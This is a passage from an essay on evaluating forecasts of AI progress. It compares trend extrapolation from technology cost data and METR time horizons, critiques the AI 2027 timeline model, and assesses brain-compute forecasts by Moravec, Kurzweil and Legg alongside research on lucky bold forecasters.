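The best evidence on this comes from outside AI. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. For each past year, they forecast later costs using only the latest six years of costs available at that point, assuming that the average rate of change would continue. This produced 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, to compare with actual costs.

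In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. A forecast can go wrong because of the shocks, or because the forecaster has misjudged the fixed amount. If he looks *τ* years ahead and has *m* yearly changes to go on, then

mean squared error ∝ *τ* + *τ*²/*m*.

The *τ* term comes from the shocks, and the *τ*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the rate. An error about the rate grows every year, as Cotra's error about algorithmic progress did. The two terms are equal when *τ* = *m*, so when a forecast covers a longer period than the data behind it, misjudging the rate is expected to add more error than the shocks do.

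The actual errors grew with *τ* much as the formula predicts, though the squared errors were about twice as large, because good years tend to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this and then forecast the price of solar panels from 33 yearly changes up to 2013. Their figures imply a median 2030 price of about 18% of the 2013 price, with a standard error of a factor of 2.8 in either direction. They gave about a 5% chance that the price would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013.

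The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Over longer periods, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied. Errors shrank as the forecasts used more years of past data, up to 16, the most that Farmer and Lafond tried. They also mention that for several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

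Béla Nagy and colleagues had compared several rules in 2013, on nearly the same data. Two performed about equally well: Moore's law, in its general form that costs fall by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, which relates the fall in cost to the total amount produced so far. In their abstract, which *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes, they conclude that technological progress is forecastable, with the square root of the logarithmic error growing at about 2.5% a year.

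Such agreement between methods is less reassuring than it looks. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), when one of these two laws forecasts too high a value, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. Both laws extrapolate from the past, though in different ways, so both fail when past trends don't continue.

### Trends that ended

The backtests may overstate how well extrapolation works, because Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies after seeing each full series. They left out 13 others whose improvement was not statistically significant, including crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the past could not have made this selection. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use on a satellite in 1958. Since then solar power has become more than 2,000 times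 cheaper and nuclear electricity two or three times more expensive. Someone in 1960 would have had no cost trend to tell them apart, yet people now show the solar graph as an example of a reliable trend.

Farmer and Lafond say that removing various series made little difference to their results, but this doesn't show what adding stalled series would have done. They reasonably selected for improvement because they wanted to study improving technologies, but this means their error bars apply only if the trend continues.

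Critics also object that a trend lasts only as long as whatever drives it. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post on the recent growth in AI time horizons, makes this argument about reinforcement learning. Companies had recently begun to devote much more of their compute to it. That amount could grow tenfold quickly while it was a small share of the compute budget, but once the share was sizable, it could grow only as fast as the budget. The post therefore forecast a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027.

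But another driver often takes over. Although Farmer and Lafond accept that every technology has its own causes and that some of their series contain clear breaks, they could still forecast without knowing those causes. Their forecast errors include the effects of the breaks. In AI, as the last section described, gains from reinforcement learning and longer answers arrived at about the time gains from bigger pre-training runs became harder to see. This may have been lucky for people who were extrapolating, but that kind of luck recurs in a field where many people are looking for the next improvement.

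Extrapolating a trend over a period much shorter than the data cover is a sensible default, as long as the forecaster gives error bars. A long extrapolation needs an argument that whatever drives the trend will last, or an explanation of what will replace it.

### One year of METR's time horizons

METR publishes an influential trend line of AI progress. It estimates how long a skilled human would need to complete each of a set of software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve to find the task length at which each model's success rate falls to 50%. This length is the model's time horizon. In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019.

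Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, with a horizon of about 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later. A forecaster who continues the trend with a doubling time of *D* days expects a horizon of

60 × 2<sup>346/*D*</sup> minutes,

which is 3.2 hours if *D* is 207. METR's measured value for Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) notes, so the forecast was too low by a factor of nearly four. The growth over that year implies a doubling time of about 97 days.

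In January 2026, METR re-estimated its time horizons using 228 tasks instead of 170 and calculated doubling times for several periods (METR, 2026). These doubling times lead to very different forecasts for the same day.

| Data behind the doubling time | Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 | Known in spring 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, as first published | 207 days | 3.2 hours | Yes |
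| From 2024, a tentative range in the first report | 3–5 months | 5–14 hours | Yes |
| From 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.3 hours | No |
| From 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 6.2 hours | No |
| From 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 9 hours | No |
| From 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 15 hours | No |

The 89-day figure comes closest to the measured horizon, but nobody could have used it in February 2025. METR fitted it to models released during the following year, including Opus 4.5, so it partly describes the year it seems to forecast. However, *METR Time Horizons* points out that METR's first report had already noted a possible shorter doubling time of three to five months since 2024, based on only six models.

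A forecaster who had used that range would have done much better than one who used the whole series, but she would have gone against the backtests, which suggest using as many years as possible. If she chose the recent data only because they were exciting, her success was fairly lucky. If she chose them because companies had started training models to act as agents, she had a reason, which METR had also mentioned. But METR had also warned that this might be a one-time gain, after which growth would slow again. Given what people knew in early 2025, both rates were defensible, and an honest forecast would have given a wide range.

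Farmer and Lafond's results give a rough idea of how wide the forecast's range should have been. They found that the faster a technology improves, the more erratic its progress is. The fastest in their sample, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year, while METR's horizons had been growing by a factor of about 3.4 a year. If their relationship holds at that speed, a one-year forecast from six years of data has a standard error of a factor of about 2.7. The forecast should then have been "3.2 hours, probably between 1 and 9", and the measured 12 hours is about 1.3 standard errors away, which is unremarkable. This estimate goes beyond the range of their data, and task lengths aren't costs, but it suggests that the miss counts more against this particular line than against the method of extrapolating trends.

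The starting value makes less difference. METR's confidence interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes, and even 106 minutes leads to only 5.6 hours at the slow rate. ErnestScribbler (2026) changed the measure in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysing METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. That error would change the 60 minutes and the 12 hours by the same factor, so it can't explain why the forecast was too low. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could affect the doubling time.

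METR assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and re-estimates the horizons of 26 models. It finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, while beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This easy stretch can't explain the growth from 60 minutes to 12 hours, which happened entirely on the harder part of the scale. It still seems a reason to distrust the faster doubling times, because part of the rapid growth since 2023 took place on it.

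METR first published about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then lowered this to 12 when it corrected its analysis in March 2026. The correction reduced the values of recent models by up to 20%. Compared with the first figure, the 89-day forecast would have looked almost perfect. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, since the best models can do nearly all of them. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a measured human time, and the others relied on estimates. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and would say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. That was already close to what the 2019–2025 trend implied for the end of 2026, which Cotra put at somewhat under 20 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

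METR extended the series in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Whether the trend has held increasingly depends on the kind of task.

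### AI 2027 and a date that ignored its data

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and others, describes AI becoming superintelligent during 2027. In an appendix, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The simpler of their two methods turned METR's horizons into dates as follows.

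Jurkovic and Lifland started from the horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 15 minutes, and a current doubling time of 4.5 months. Each then chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, and Lifland chose 10 years to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks. They gave a little over 40% weight each to an exponential curve, in which the doubling time stays the same, and a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Finally, they added some months for the AI to become cheap and fast, and shortened the whole period to allow for AI speeding up AI research. They repeated the calculation many times with different values to get a range of dates.

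titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, found the most serious fault in the superexponential curve. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, worked out the formula from the appendix's code. If the first doubling takes *T*<sub>0</sub> months and each later one takes 0.9 times as long, then *n* doublings take

*T* = *T*<sub>0</sub> × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) / 0.1 months.

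As *n* grows, 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> shrinks towards zero, so *T* can never exceed 10 × *T*<sub>0</sub>. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of where it started or what horizon a superhuman coder needs. A Reddit user had noticed this by changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The table gives the months needed in each case, before any speed-up from AI research and counting 167 working hours to a month.

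| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 | 45 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 | 45 |

Making the first AI 60 billion times less capable delays the date by more than 13 years on the constant curve, but by only 8 to 15 months on the accelerating curve. The date on that curve depends almost entirely on the 4.5 months and the 10%. The appendix gave little evidence for the 10%, and the original code treated it as exactly known.

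Despite the fault, the forecast still depended partly on data. When the Reddit user ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still the middle of 2026, but the median was 2035 because the other curves responded to the change. titotal's criticism is strongest against the early dates, which made AI 2027 famous.

titotal also drew six curves that could each claim to fit METR's data, given a plausible story about which points to ignore. On a plain continuation of METR's trend, Jurkovic's threshold would fall in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. A version that treated the pace of 2024–25 as the new normal gave 2027 and 2029, while one in which progress soon ran out never reached either. AI 2027's own superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's settings, reached both thresholds during 2026. In the summer of 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo still placed the milestone in the future, so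 that curve was almost certainly too fast.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They agreed that a graph they had shared didn't represent their model, withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They still defended the acceleration. Lifland argued that going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years is probably much easier than going from one day to ten, because projects that long demand few skills that shorter ones don't. He said that without any built-in acceleration, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, though still above 10% on their other assumptions. He considered theirs the "least bad" model available.

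They also preferred their second method, which relied less on the time horizon. It began with the date at which AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, and ended with direct guesses about five remaining gaps. titotal found that the code used dates the forecasters had entered themselves instead of the curve that the appendix had fitted to RE-Bench scores, so the method relied on the data less than it appeared to.

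Other readers disagreed about how much this mattered. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that much of the dispute concerns how closely a model has to match past data, and that titotal sometimes asked for too much. *The practical value of flawed models*, which defends using models like this one for planning, admits that its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. Changing that parameter is a variation test that anyone could have run on the day of publication.

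An update to the model in mid-2025 treated the 10% as uncertain and moved the median dates to 2029 and 2030. The AI Futures Project replaced the model on 31 December 2025. In the summer of 2026 it stopped relying on time horizons alone, partly because people disagree so much about whether the horizons' growth will accelerate. It now prefers to measure coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The target is now an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

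In its simplest form, the new method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20, which works out as

5 × log<sub>2</sub>(19/1) ≈ 21 months.

If the present uplift were only 1.04, his lower bound, the same calculation would give about 44 months. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, it would give 15 months. The forecast date therefore depends on the data, as it should, but the data are mostly surveys and personal estimates of how much faster programmers work.

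Kokotajlo was struck that calculations from uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The evidence from Moore's and Wright's laws suggests caution about that agreement. All three calculations extrapolate the same few years of progress, and one person guessed the main settings for each.

### What a roughly accurate path shows

The AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 by dividing the actual pace of progress by the predicted pace. It reported about 65% overall, after averaging within categories such as compute and revenue. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so compute made up nearly half the weight. AI 2027 forecast that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by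 mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion.

In the summer of 2026 the authors gave a new range of 70 to 90%, and Kokotajlo worked with 75%. The second grading left out older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had done badly, so the rise from 65% doesn't mean that AI progress had caught up with the scenario.

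Grades like these also depend on which prediction the judge uses. METR's 80% horizons advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph the authors had published. That graph contained an error, and the authors consider the first comparison fairer. But the graph was what most readers saw, and the first comparison used one of the runs that happened to produce a superhuman coder in March 2027, so a judge should record both numbers.

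Even if we accept the 1.04, it provides little evidence about the disputed part of the model, because the two curves begin almost identically. Starting from 15 minutes, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives an 80% horizon of 95 minutes after a year, and the accelerating curve gives 115 minutes. METR's intervals for individual models are far wider than this difference; for Opus 4.5, the interval for the 50% horizon runs from about 3 to 12 hours. So a good fit in 2025 was nearly as likely without the acceleration as with it. The curves differ much more later, giving 10 hours and 38 hours after two years, and 64 hours and about five working years after three.

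The fit supports what the curves share, a doubling time well under the seven months METR had published. Lifland and Jurkovic deserve some credit for taking the recent speed-up seriously. But the acceleration, which produced the early dates, has hardly been tested. Time horizons may not be able to test it, because the curves separate clearly only at lengths where METR no longer trusts its original tasks.

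The scenario's dates also didn't come from the model. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. One commenter on titotal's critique took the appendix to be a check that this timeline didn't contradict known trends. If that is right, a roughly accurate path is evidence for Kokotajlo's judgement, which the record of "What 2026 Looks Like" already supported, and not for the formula. Lifland disputes part of this. He says working on the model changed both men's opinions, and that Kokotajlo moved to 2028 largely because of it.

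There is now some evidence for a separate part of the model, the speed-up from AI doing AI research. METR investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. AI 2027 had predicted that AI would make algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, described the finding as several months ahead of the scenario.

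The two figures of 1.9 measure different things, since one covers all progress on an index of benchmarks and the other covers only progress in algorithms. The finding also concerns a single company and uses that company's own index, and METR published its report with heavy redactions. Still, the finding matches the scenario in both cause and size, which the time horizons could not do. It also bears on the objection that trends end when their drivers do, because here a new driver seems to have made the trend steeper.

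Changing the measure again gives a less favourable result. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these forecasts with OpenAI's figures on the length of research tasks that its AI systems complete in real work. At an 80% success rate, that length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. Naam attributes the gap to the benchmarks, which favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. The figures count against the next step in the argument, from long horizons on METR's tasks to an AI that can do a researcher's job. They don't show that AI 2027's horizon forecast was wrong, because four months is a short period and AI 2027 stated its horizons in METR's terms.

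## Counting the other forecasters: brain-compute dates from Moravec to Legg

When enough people name a date, someone will name the right one, and a few years later hardly anyone remembers the others. So before crediting a correct forecast, a judge should count the rival forecasters and how many of them used the same method. This is the fifth step, and it can change the verdict on a forecast that did well on the other four.

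Suppose 100 people each name a date for human-level AI, and their dates spread evenly over 60 years. About 8 of the dates (100 × 5/60) will fall within any given five-year window, even if everybody is guessing. The chance that at least one guesser lands in the right window is over 99.9%, and with only ten guessers it is still 58%. Somebody getting the date right is therefore almost no evidence that anybody can forecast it.

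A hit is still some evidence of skill. Suppose five of the 100 have real skill and name the right window half the time. They produce 2.5 hits on average, and the other 95 produce about 7.9. Someone who hits then has a 24% chance of being skilled, up from 5%, but is still more likely to be a lucky guesser.

People who use the same method shouldn't count as separate forecasters. If the 100 people use four methods, 25 to each, and everyone using the same method gets the same date, the average number of hits is still about 8. But 71% of the time nobody hits, and the rest of the time at least 25 people do. Those 25 would look like a strong consensus, even though they made only one guess between them.

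Nobody has a complete list of the people who have forecast dates for AI, and those missing are probably the ones who were wrong. It's easier to follow a single method through its history. One of the oldest methods is to estimate how fast the human brain computes and then predict when computers will be as fast.

### One method, several dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) names three pioneers of this method. By its account, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that general AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted the late 2020s. Cotra's *Biological Anchors* is a later form of the method, based on the computation needed to train a brain-like system instead of the speed needed to run one.

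Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, one of the best understood nervous tissues. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, each with a million points, and robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Matching the retina would therefore take about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

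Moravec checked this estimate against chess. Deep Blue's chips were equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS computer, one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This check is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's fraction separately. Moravec's own numbers also allow a much lower estimate. He gave the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons instead of size would have put the brain at 1 million MIPS, a third of Deep Blue's power.

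Moravec expected intelligence to follow because, he thought, AI had always improved as fast as researchers' computers did. From 1960 to 1990, AI programs typically ran at about 1 MIPS, because falling prices gave more researchers computers rather than giving each researcher a faster one. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS in 1998, and programs began to read text and recognise speech.

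The 1998 paper contains at least three dates, so a reader could quote Moravec for 2008, the 2020s or the 2040s. He expected the biggest supercomputers to be more than powerful enough within a decade, or by about 2008, and home computers to be powerful enough before 2030. He also compared computers' progress to a flood that had covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem-proving, and wrote that it would cover the highest peaks, such as hand-eye coordination and social interaction, "within another half century", or by about 2048.

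Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* also gave different dates for different machines. He estimated the brain's computing power at 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, and expected that much power in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Much of the apparent change in his forecasts from 2010 to 2040 comes from comparing different machines and different abilities.

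In a published exchange, Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depends on the median researcher's computer or on the largest computer available to any researcher. If it depends on the median, Hanson pointed out, we could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else. The choice greatly affects the forecast date, because a $10 million machine costs 10,000 times as much as a $1,000 one, and computing power per dollar has to double about 13 times to close that gap.

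Moravec justified choosing the cheap machine by arguing that nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to develop one artificial human when millions of ordinary humans were available. He was wrong, since companies now spend far more than that on training a single model. His argument is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the same paper, where he noted that robots, unlike animals, can copy what they have learned. He expected large computers at the factory to process the training data and customers to receive finished copies. A developer who can sell millions of copies has good reason to tie up an expensive computer. The second passage describes well how companies now build AI systems.

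In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this speed by about 2019, and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge could not tell it from a person in conversation. He allowed the extra decade for software, which he expected to come largely from scanning the brain and copying how it works.

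Both men thought computing power was doubling about every year, but they allowed for different rates later on. The table starts from Moravec's 500 MIPS in 1998 and gives the year a computer would match each estimate of the brain's computing power at three rates of growth.

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> (Moravec, 1988) | 2012 | 2019 | 2027 |
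| 10<sup>14</sup> (Moravec, 1998) | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> (Kurzweil, 1999) | 2023 | 2036 | 2049 |

Moravec said that at the present rate the hardware would arrive in the 2020s. His yearly doubling gives 2016, so he must have assumed slower growth or a weaker starting machine. The hardware dates in the table run from 2012 to 2049, with no time added for software. That allowance matters about as much as the hardware date. Kurzweil allowed about ten years for software, and Moravec allowed about twenty for the last human skills, but neither calculated his figure.

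If we allow each published date five years either way, Legg's and Kurzweil's dates cover 2023 to 2034, Moravec's second date covers 2035 to 2045, and the *Biological Anchors* median of about 2050 covers 2045 to 2055. So if general AI arrives in any year from 2023 to 2055, somebody who compared computers with brains will seem to have been right. Moravec's 1988 date has already passed, even with the extra five years, and people who cite Kurzweil's date as a success for the method seldom mention Moravec's.

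### Are the late-2020s dates prescient?

Neither Kurzweil's forecast nor Legg's has resolved. Kurzweil is the most prominent person to claim foresight. He has kept to 2029, and he notes that many specialists thought human-level AI was a century away when he first gave that date, whereas many now expect it by about 2029. He deserves some credit for holding an unpopular view that later became common. But the prevailing opinion can be wrong in 2026 as it was in 1999, and many people who now give similar dates grew up reading him.

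Legg is one of them. In a 2023 interview he said that he had formed his view in about 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He had concluded that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, which would make learning algorithms that could use them very valuable, and so people would find such algorithms. By the rule about later recollections, the safest record is what he wrote on his blog at the end of 2011. There he left his forecast unchanged once again, as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. (A log-normal distribution is a lopsided curve with a long tail on the late side.)

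If the curve starts at the end of 2011, the median of Legg's forecast is about 2027, with a 10% chance of arrival before 2021 and a 10% chance after 2036. The forecast therefore puts almost half of its probability before late 2026. If general AI hasn't arrived by then, a rival who had put all his probability after 2026 would already be nearly one bit ahead of Legg, the same lead Yudkowsky gained over Christiano from the olympiad. Legg's forecast was a range, so evidence about it has been accumulating for years, although people who call him prescient are thinking of 2028.

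The two men would also deserve different amounts of credit if general AI came in 2028 or 2029. Kurzweil's forecast assumed that the software would come from copying the brain, but today's systems learn mostly from text. Legg's reasons are much closer to what has happened, though they count for less because they are recollections from 2023.

The hardware forecasts are easier to judge, and Moravec's did better. IBM's Roadrunner passed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 2008, ten times his estimate for the brain. His home-computer forecast was also on course in 2015. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, found the prices of the time "pretty consistent" with his graph, though a unit of computation cost about three times what the graph implied. By her conversion, 100 million MIPS is about 43 trillion arithmetic operations a second. In late 2022 the chip company Nvidia began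 selling a graphics card that performs roughly 80 trillion for about $1,600. That is close enough to a $1,000 computer to count the date as correct.

Kurzweil's hardware date was clearly wrong. A graphics card that cost about $1,000 in 2019 fell short of his 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> by a factor of at least several hundred. If general AI nevertheless arrives in 2029, he will have been right because two errors offset each other. He overestimated what cheap computers could do, and he failed to foresee how much companies would spend on expensive ones. The forecaster whose hardware forecast was better will have predicted general AI about ten years too late.

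### When a bold hit counts against the forecaster

Counting the unsuccessful forecasters reduces the credit due for an accurate prediction. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that accurately predicting an extreme event can also be a sign of poor judgement. They define forecasting ability as average accuracy over a wide range of forecasts, and support their argument with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a survey of professional economists.

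Inflation forecasts illustrate the mechanism. Suppose that inflation differs from its long-run average by a random amount, typically one percentage point, and that each forecaster sees a clue that is typically off by one point. Half of the variation in the clues is noise, so the best forecast moves only half as far from the average as the clue does. A careful forecaster makes this correction, and an excitable one takes the clue at face value. In a year when inflation is two points above average, the excitable forecaster has a 50% chance of predicting inflation at least that high. The careful one has about a 2% chance, because her clue would have to be at least four points above average. Yet over all years, his average squared error is twice hers.

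Fang gives much the same explanation in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, saying that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions. Denrell says that in the laboratory, the people who made extreme predictions were those who tolerated risk and didn't mind disagreeing with others.

The economists came from the *Wall Street Journal*'s regular survey. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) describes how Denrell and Fang took the forecasts of about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted a prediction as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average. The economists who were best at calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The one with the largest number and highest proportion of accurate extreme forecasts had "by far, the worst forecasting record". Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the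 Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, adds that the people closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate.

Sung Won Sohn, then the head of a bank, ranked first in the survey for 2005. He had visited a company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans and concluded that people had money to spend. He then raised his forecasts of growth and inflation while others were lowering theirs. He had placed 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rankings.

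How far a hit should lower our opinion depends on the mix of forecasters. Suppose that 10% of them call half of all extreme events, because they predict extremes half the time regardless of the evidence. The careful 90% call only 4% of the extremes that occur. When an extreme event happens, the successful callers consist of

0.10 × 0.50 = 5% of all forecasters, who are indiscriminate, and

0.90 × 0.04 = 3.6%, who are careful.

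So indiscriminate forecasters make up only a tenth of the total but 58% of those who got it right. If the calls are independent, their share rises to about 95% among forecasters with two hits, because 2.5% of all forecasters are indiscriminate and have two hits, while only 0.14% are careful and have two. Denrell likewise says in an article by Warwick Business School that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke.

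The calculation leaves out people who really can foresee extremes. Suppose that 1% of forecasters predict 60% of the extremes that occur and seldom raise a false alarm, and that the careful group shrinks to 89%. These experts make up only 7% of forecasters with one hit and 12% of those with two, because indiscriminate forecasters hit nearly as often. False alarms separate the two groups much faster than hits do, since an indiscriminate forecaster has a 50% chance of predicting an extreme in every quiet period. Each quiet period in which someone predicts nothing unusual therefore roughly halves the odds that she is indiscriminate.

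Keohane applies this to Nouriel Roubini, an economist who became famous for warning in 2006 of a housing bust and a severe recession. In 2008 and 2009 Roubini predicted that the government would have to close the markets for a week or two, that oil would stay below $40 throughout 2009, and that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year. The markets stayed open, oil ended the year just under $80, and the index closed above 1,115. These are real misses, but Keohane picked them, and a fair judgment of Roubini's record would have to count all of his forecasts, not just his worst ones or his best one.

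A reviewer on the market blog Daily Speculations objected that the study's three years of old data were too few, and wondered why the sample began and ended where it did. This is a serious objection, because a survey held every six months yields only about seven rounds in that time, all from a single economic period. The reviewer also thought that the result followed from how Denrell and Fang had measured success with extremes. That measure had a correlation of 0.53 with a forecaster's average error, and forecasters who stray far from the average naturally tend to have larger errors. But this is more or less what Denrell and Fang were claiming. Even at face value, a correlation of 0.53 accounts for only 28% of the variation in forecasters' average error, so some people who called extremes correctly must have had decent records.

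### The rest of Kurzweil's record

By Denrell and Fang's argument, a judge should look at Kurzweil's other forecasts before deciding how much weight to give his date for AI. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 147 of his own predictions and counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups together give his often-quoted score of 86%.

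Other people's scores are much lower. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the 1999 book's predictions for 2009 into well over a hundred statements and asked volunteers to judge them. The volunteers judged about as many true as false, according to the results he published on LessWrong in 2013. He repeated the exercise in 2020 with about a hundred statements on 2019, and the volunteers judged more than half of them false.

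Part of the difference comes from how generously the grader reads each claim. Kurzweil predicted that a supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops, or 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, by 2009. The fastest machine that year managed less than a tenth of this. When critics pointed this out, he replied that he regarded Google's computers, taken together, as a giant supercomputer that could do it. A grader who had written down the prediction beforehand as one machine reaching that speed would have marked it wrong. Other claims were about how common a technology would be, such as his prediction that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Speech recognition existed by then, but most people still typed.

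Kurzweil was also grading himself in hindsight, and people naturally remember the sensible version of what they meant. The volunteers saw only the text, so they could not give him credit for what he had in mind. Armstrong's results seem closer to the truth because they depend less on one person's reading and nobody on the panel had a reputation at stake.

A score of about half would be poor for an economist forecasting next quarter's inflation, but it may be quite good for statements made ten years ahead. We can't tell, because nobody else published a comparable list in 1999. Sohn's 43rd place is informative because 54 other people answered the same questions. The lower score for 2019 still matters for the AI date, which is ten years later and comes from the same book and the same habit of extending exponential trends.

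Still, Kurzweil isn't an indiscriminate caller in Denrell and Fang's sense. Their bold forecasters could predict an extreme in every round, so their hits came from many attempts. Kurzweil has named one year for human-level AI, given reasons for it, and kept it for more than 25 years. If he had picked that year at random from the next 60, his chance of landing in the right five-year window would have been about one in twelve. Someone who had announced every January since 1999 that general AI was a year away would eventually be right, but the judge would have to count every failed forecast against her.

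Being far from the consensus doesn't automatically count against an AI forecaster either. The average forecast of 50 economists is a good guide to next quarter's inflation. Expert opinion on AI has a worse record, which includes the mistaken estimate that Go would take another ten years. Where the consensus is poor, careful people may end up far from it.

But sticking to one date is only a virtue if the forecaster would have moved it for good reason. Kurzweil's forecast of cheap hardware missed badly, his expected source of software was mostly wrong, and deep learning changed the field, yet he kept his date of 2029. His defenders can say that the errors happened to balance, so he had no need to change it. The unchanged date could also mean that it never depended much on the calculation.

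## Telling an unlucky miss from a bad forecast

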